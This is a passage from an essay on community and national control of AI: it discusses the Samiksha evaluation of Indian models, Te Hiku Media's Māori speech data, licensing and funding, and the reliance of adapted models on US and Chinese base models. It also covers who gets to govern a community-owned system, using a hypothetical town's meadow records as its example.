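Samiksha gives some evidence on whether a model made for a country serves it better. Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, both from Indian companies, did not lead either of the human rankings. The researchers left Param-1, from a government-backed Indian project, out of the human ratings because its Hindi was too inconsistent. These results show that developing a model in a country does not guarantee good answers, even in the country's most widely spoken language. They are not a fair comparison of local and foreign developers, because Param-1 is far smaller than the leading models.

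### Data, base models and money

Te Hiku had more than 30 years of broadcasts. Most small language communities have no comparable archive, and neither do the town's herders. The fix for the "wh" problem suggests that a modest amount of well-chosen speech can help, but only when a much larger collection already exists.

A community can train a speech model for one language, but it can't realistically train a general chatbot, which can cost over a billion dollars at the top end. Elmqvist and colleagues therefore concentrate on systems that adapt an existing model. *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* (Chagas, 2026) cites figures showing that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Even AI Singapore, which trained the first versions of SEA-LION from scratch, built later ones on US and Chinese models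 from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

An adapted model keeps much of what its original developer built into it. In *Beyond Bias*, Prasad, Singh and Simmons (2026) describe nine workshops they ran, mostly for artists and cultural practitioners, with more than 200 participants. Some participants trained small add-ons for an image generator on pictures they had collected. One resulting image was a Mughal-style miniature of women cycling. The participants wanted to combine that subject and style without the usual generic palace. But participants often remarked that they were still working with commercial models whose training data they couldn't inspect. The paper has no scores comparing the adapted images with the originals, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

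Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell as a route to AI "sovereignty". It finds that these products can increase domestic control over computers and data, but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and recommends that they aim to be able to choose between systems and adapt them. For a town, that would mean keeping its records and test questions in a form that it could move to another supplier.

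Community-owned data and models need continuing funding. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) reports that Te Hiku's money for speech research came from a claim over radio frequencies used for 4G, made under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. Papa Reo has seven years of funding from a government ministry. A separate project at the University of Waikato made a synthetic Māori voice, and a Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power to run it for one year. A donation like that is enough to launch a service, but a community that comes to rely on the voice will need hosting and computing power after the first year.

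A model that a community controls may also be less capable. If the 82% accuracy for mixed speech is measured by word, nearly one word in five is wrong, which matters where people switch languages mid-sentence. For chatbots, the gap may be smaller than expected. Gemma 3, which led Samiksha's head-to-head comparisons, has 27 billion parameters, and an organisation can download it and run it on its own equipment. All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest commercial systems might well do better.

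Sometimes it makes sense for a community to use a model it doesn't own. Chagas describes how Cacique Alex, an Indigenous leader in Brazil, used generative AI to understand the legal language of a bill that threatened his community's rights. He checked the answer with someone the community trusted before acting on it. Waiting for a locally owned model would have left him without this help when he needed it.

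### Who speaks for the community

Chagas argues that leaders, teachers and health workers in Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian communities already act as trusted go-betweens for technology, and that official programmes should recognise them. She adds that local leaders don't necessarily represent their communities, which have their own disagreements about who may speak for them. Money and a powerful tool could make those disagreements worse, since whoever controls the model controls a record of what people say to it.

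Māori have disagreed openly about these questions. *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) criticises existing approaches for relying on European views of Māori society and proposes six new licences. It also matters which group within a community holds ownership. Keegan, the computer scientist behind the synthetic voice at Waikato, wants guardianship to rest with the three tribes of the woman who lent her voice, not with the university. But each tribe contains smaller kinship groups, and her relatives might disagree with tribal leaders about who should be allowed to use her voice.

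Te Hiku's licence gives it wide discretion over requests, because somebody has to judge whether each one fits Māori customs. This discretion lets Te Hiku refuse a surveillance company that has found a loophole in the wording, but it would also let a less scrupulous organisation refuse its critics. Publishing the reasons for refusals, except where they would reveal protected knowledge, would make abuse easier to spot while preserving the power to refuse.

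In the town, the families with the largest herds could easily end up running a meadow system, because they know the most about grazing and turn up to every meeting. They could then record the boundaries as they remember them. The council could reserve places on the group that runs the system for smallholders and residents without animals, and let anyone see and challenge an entry. The council should also prevent the group from seeing residents' private questions, since its members may be neighbours of the woman who wants a fence.
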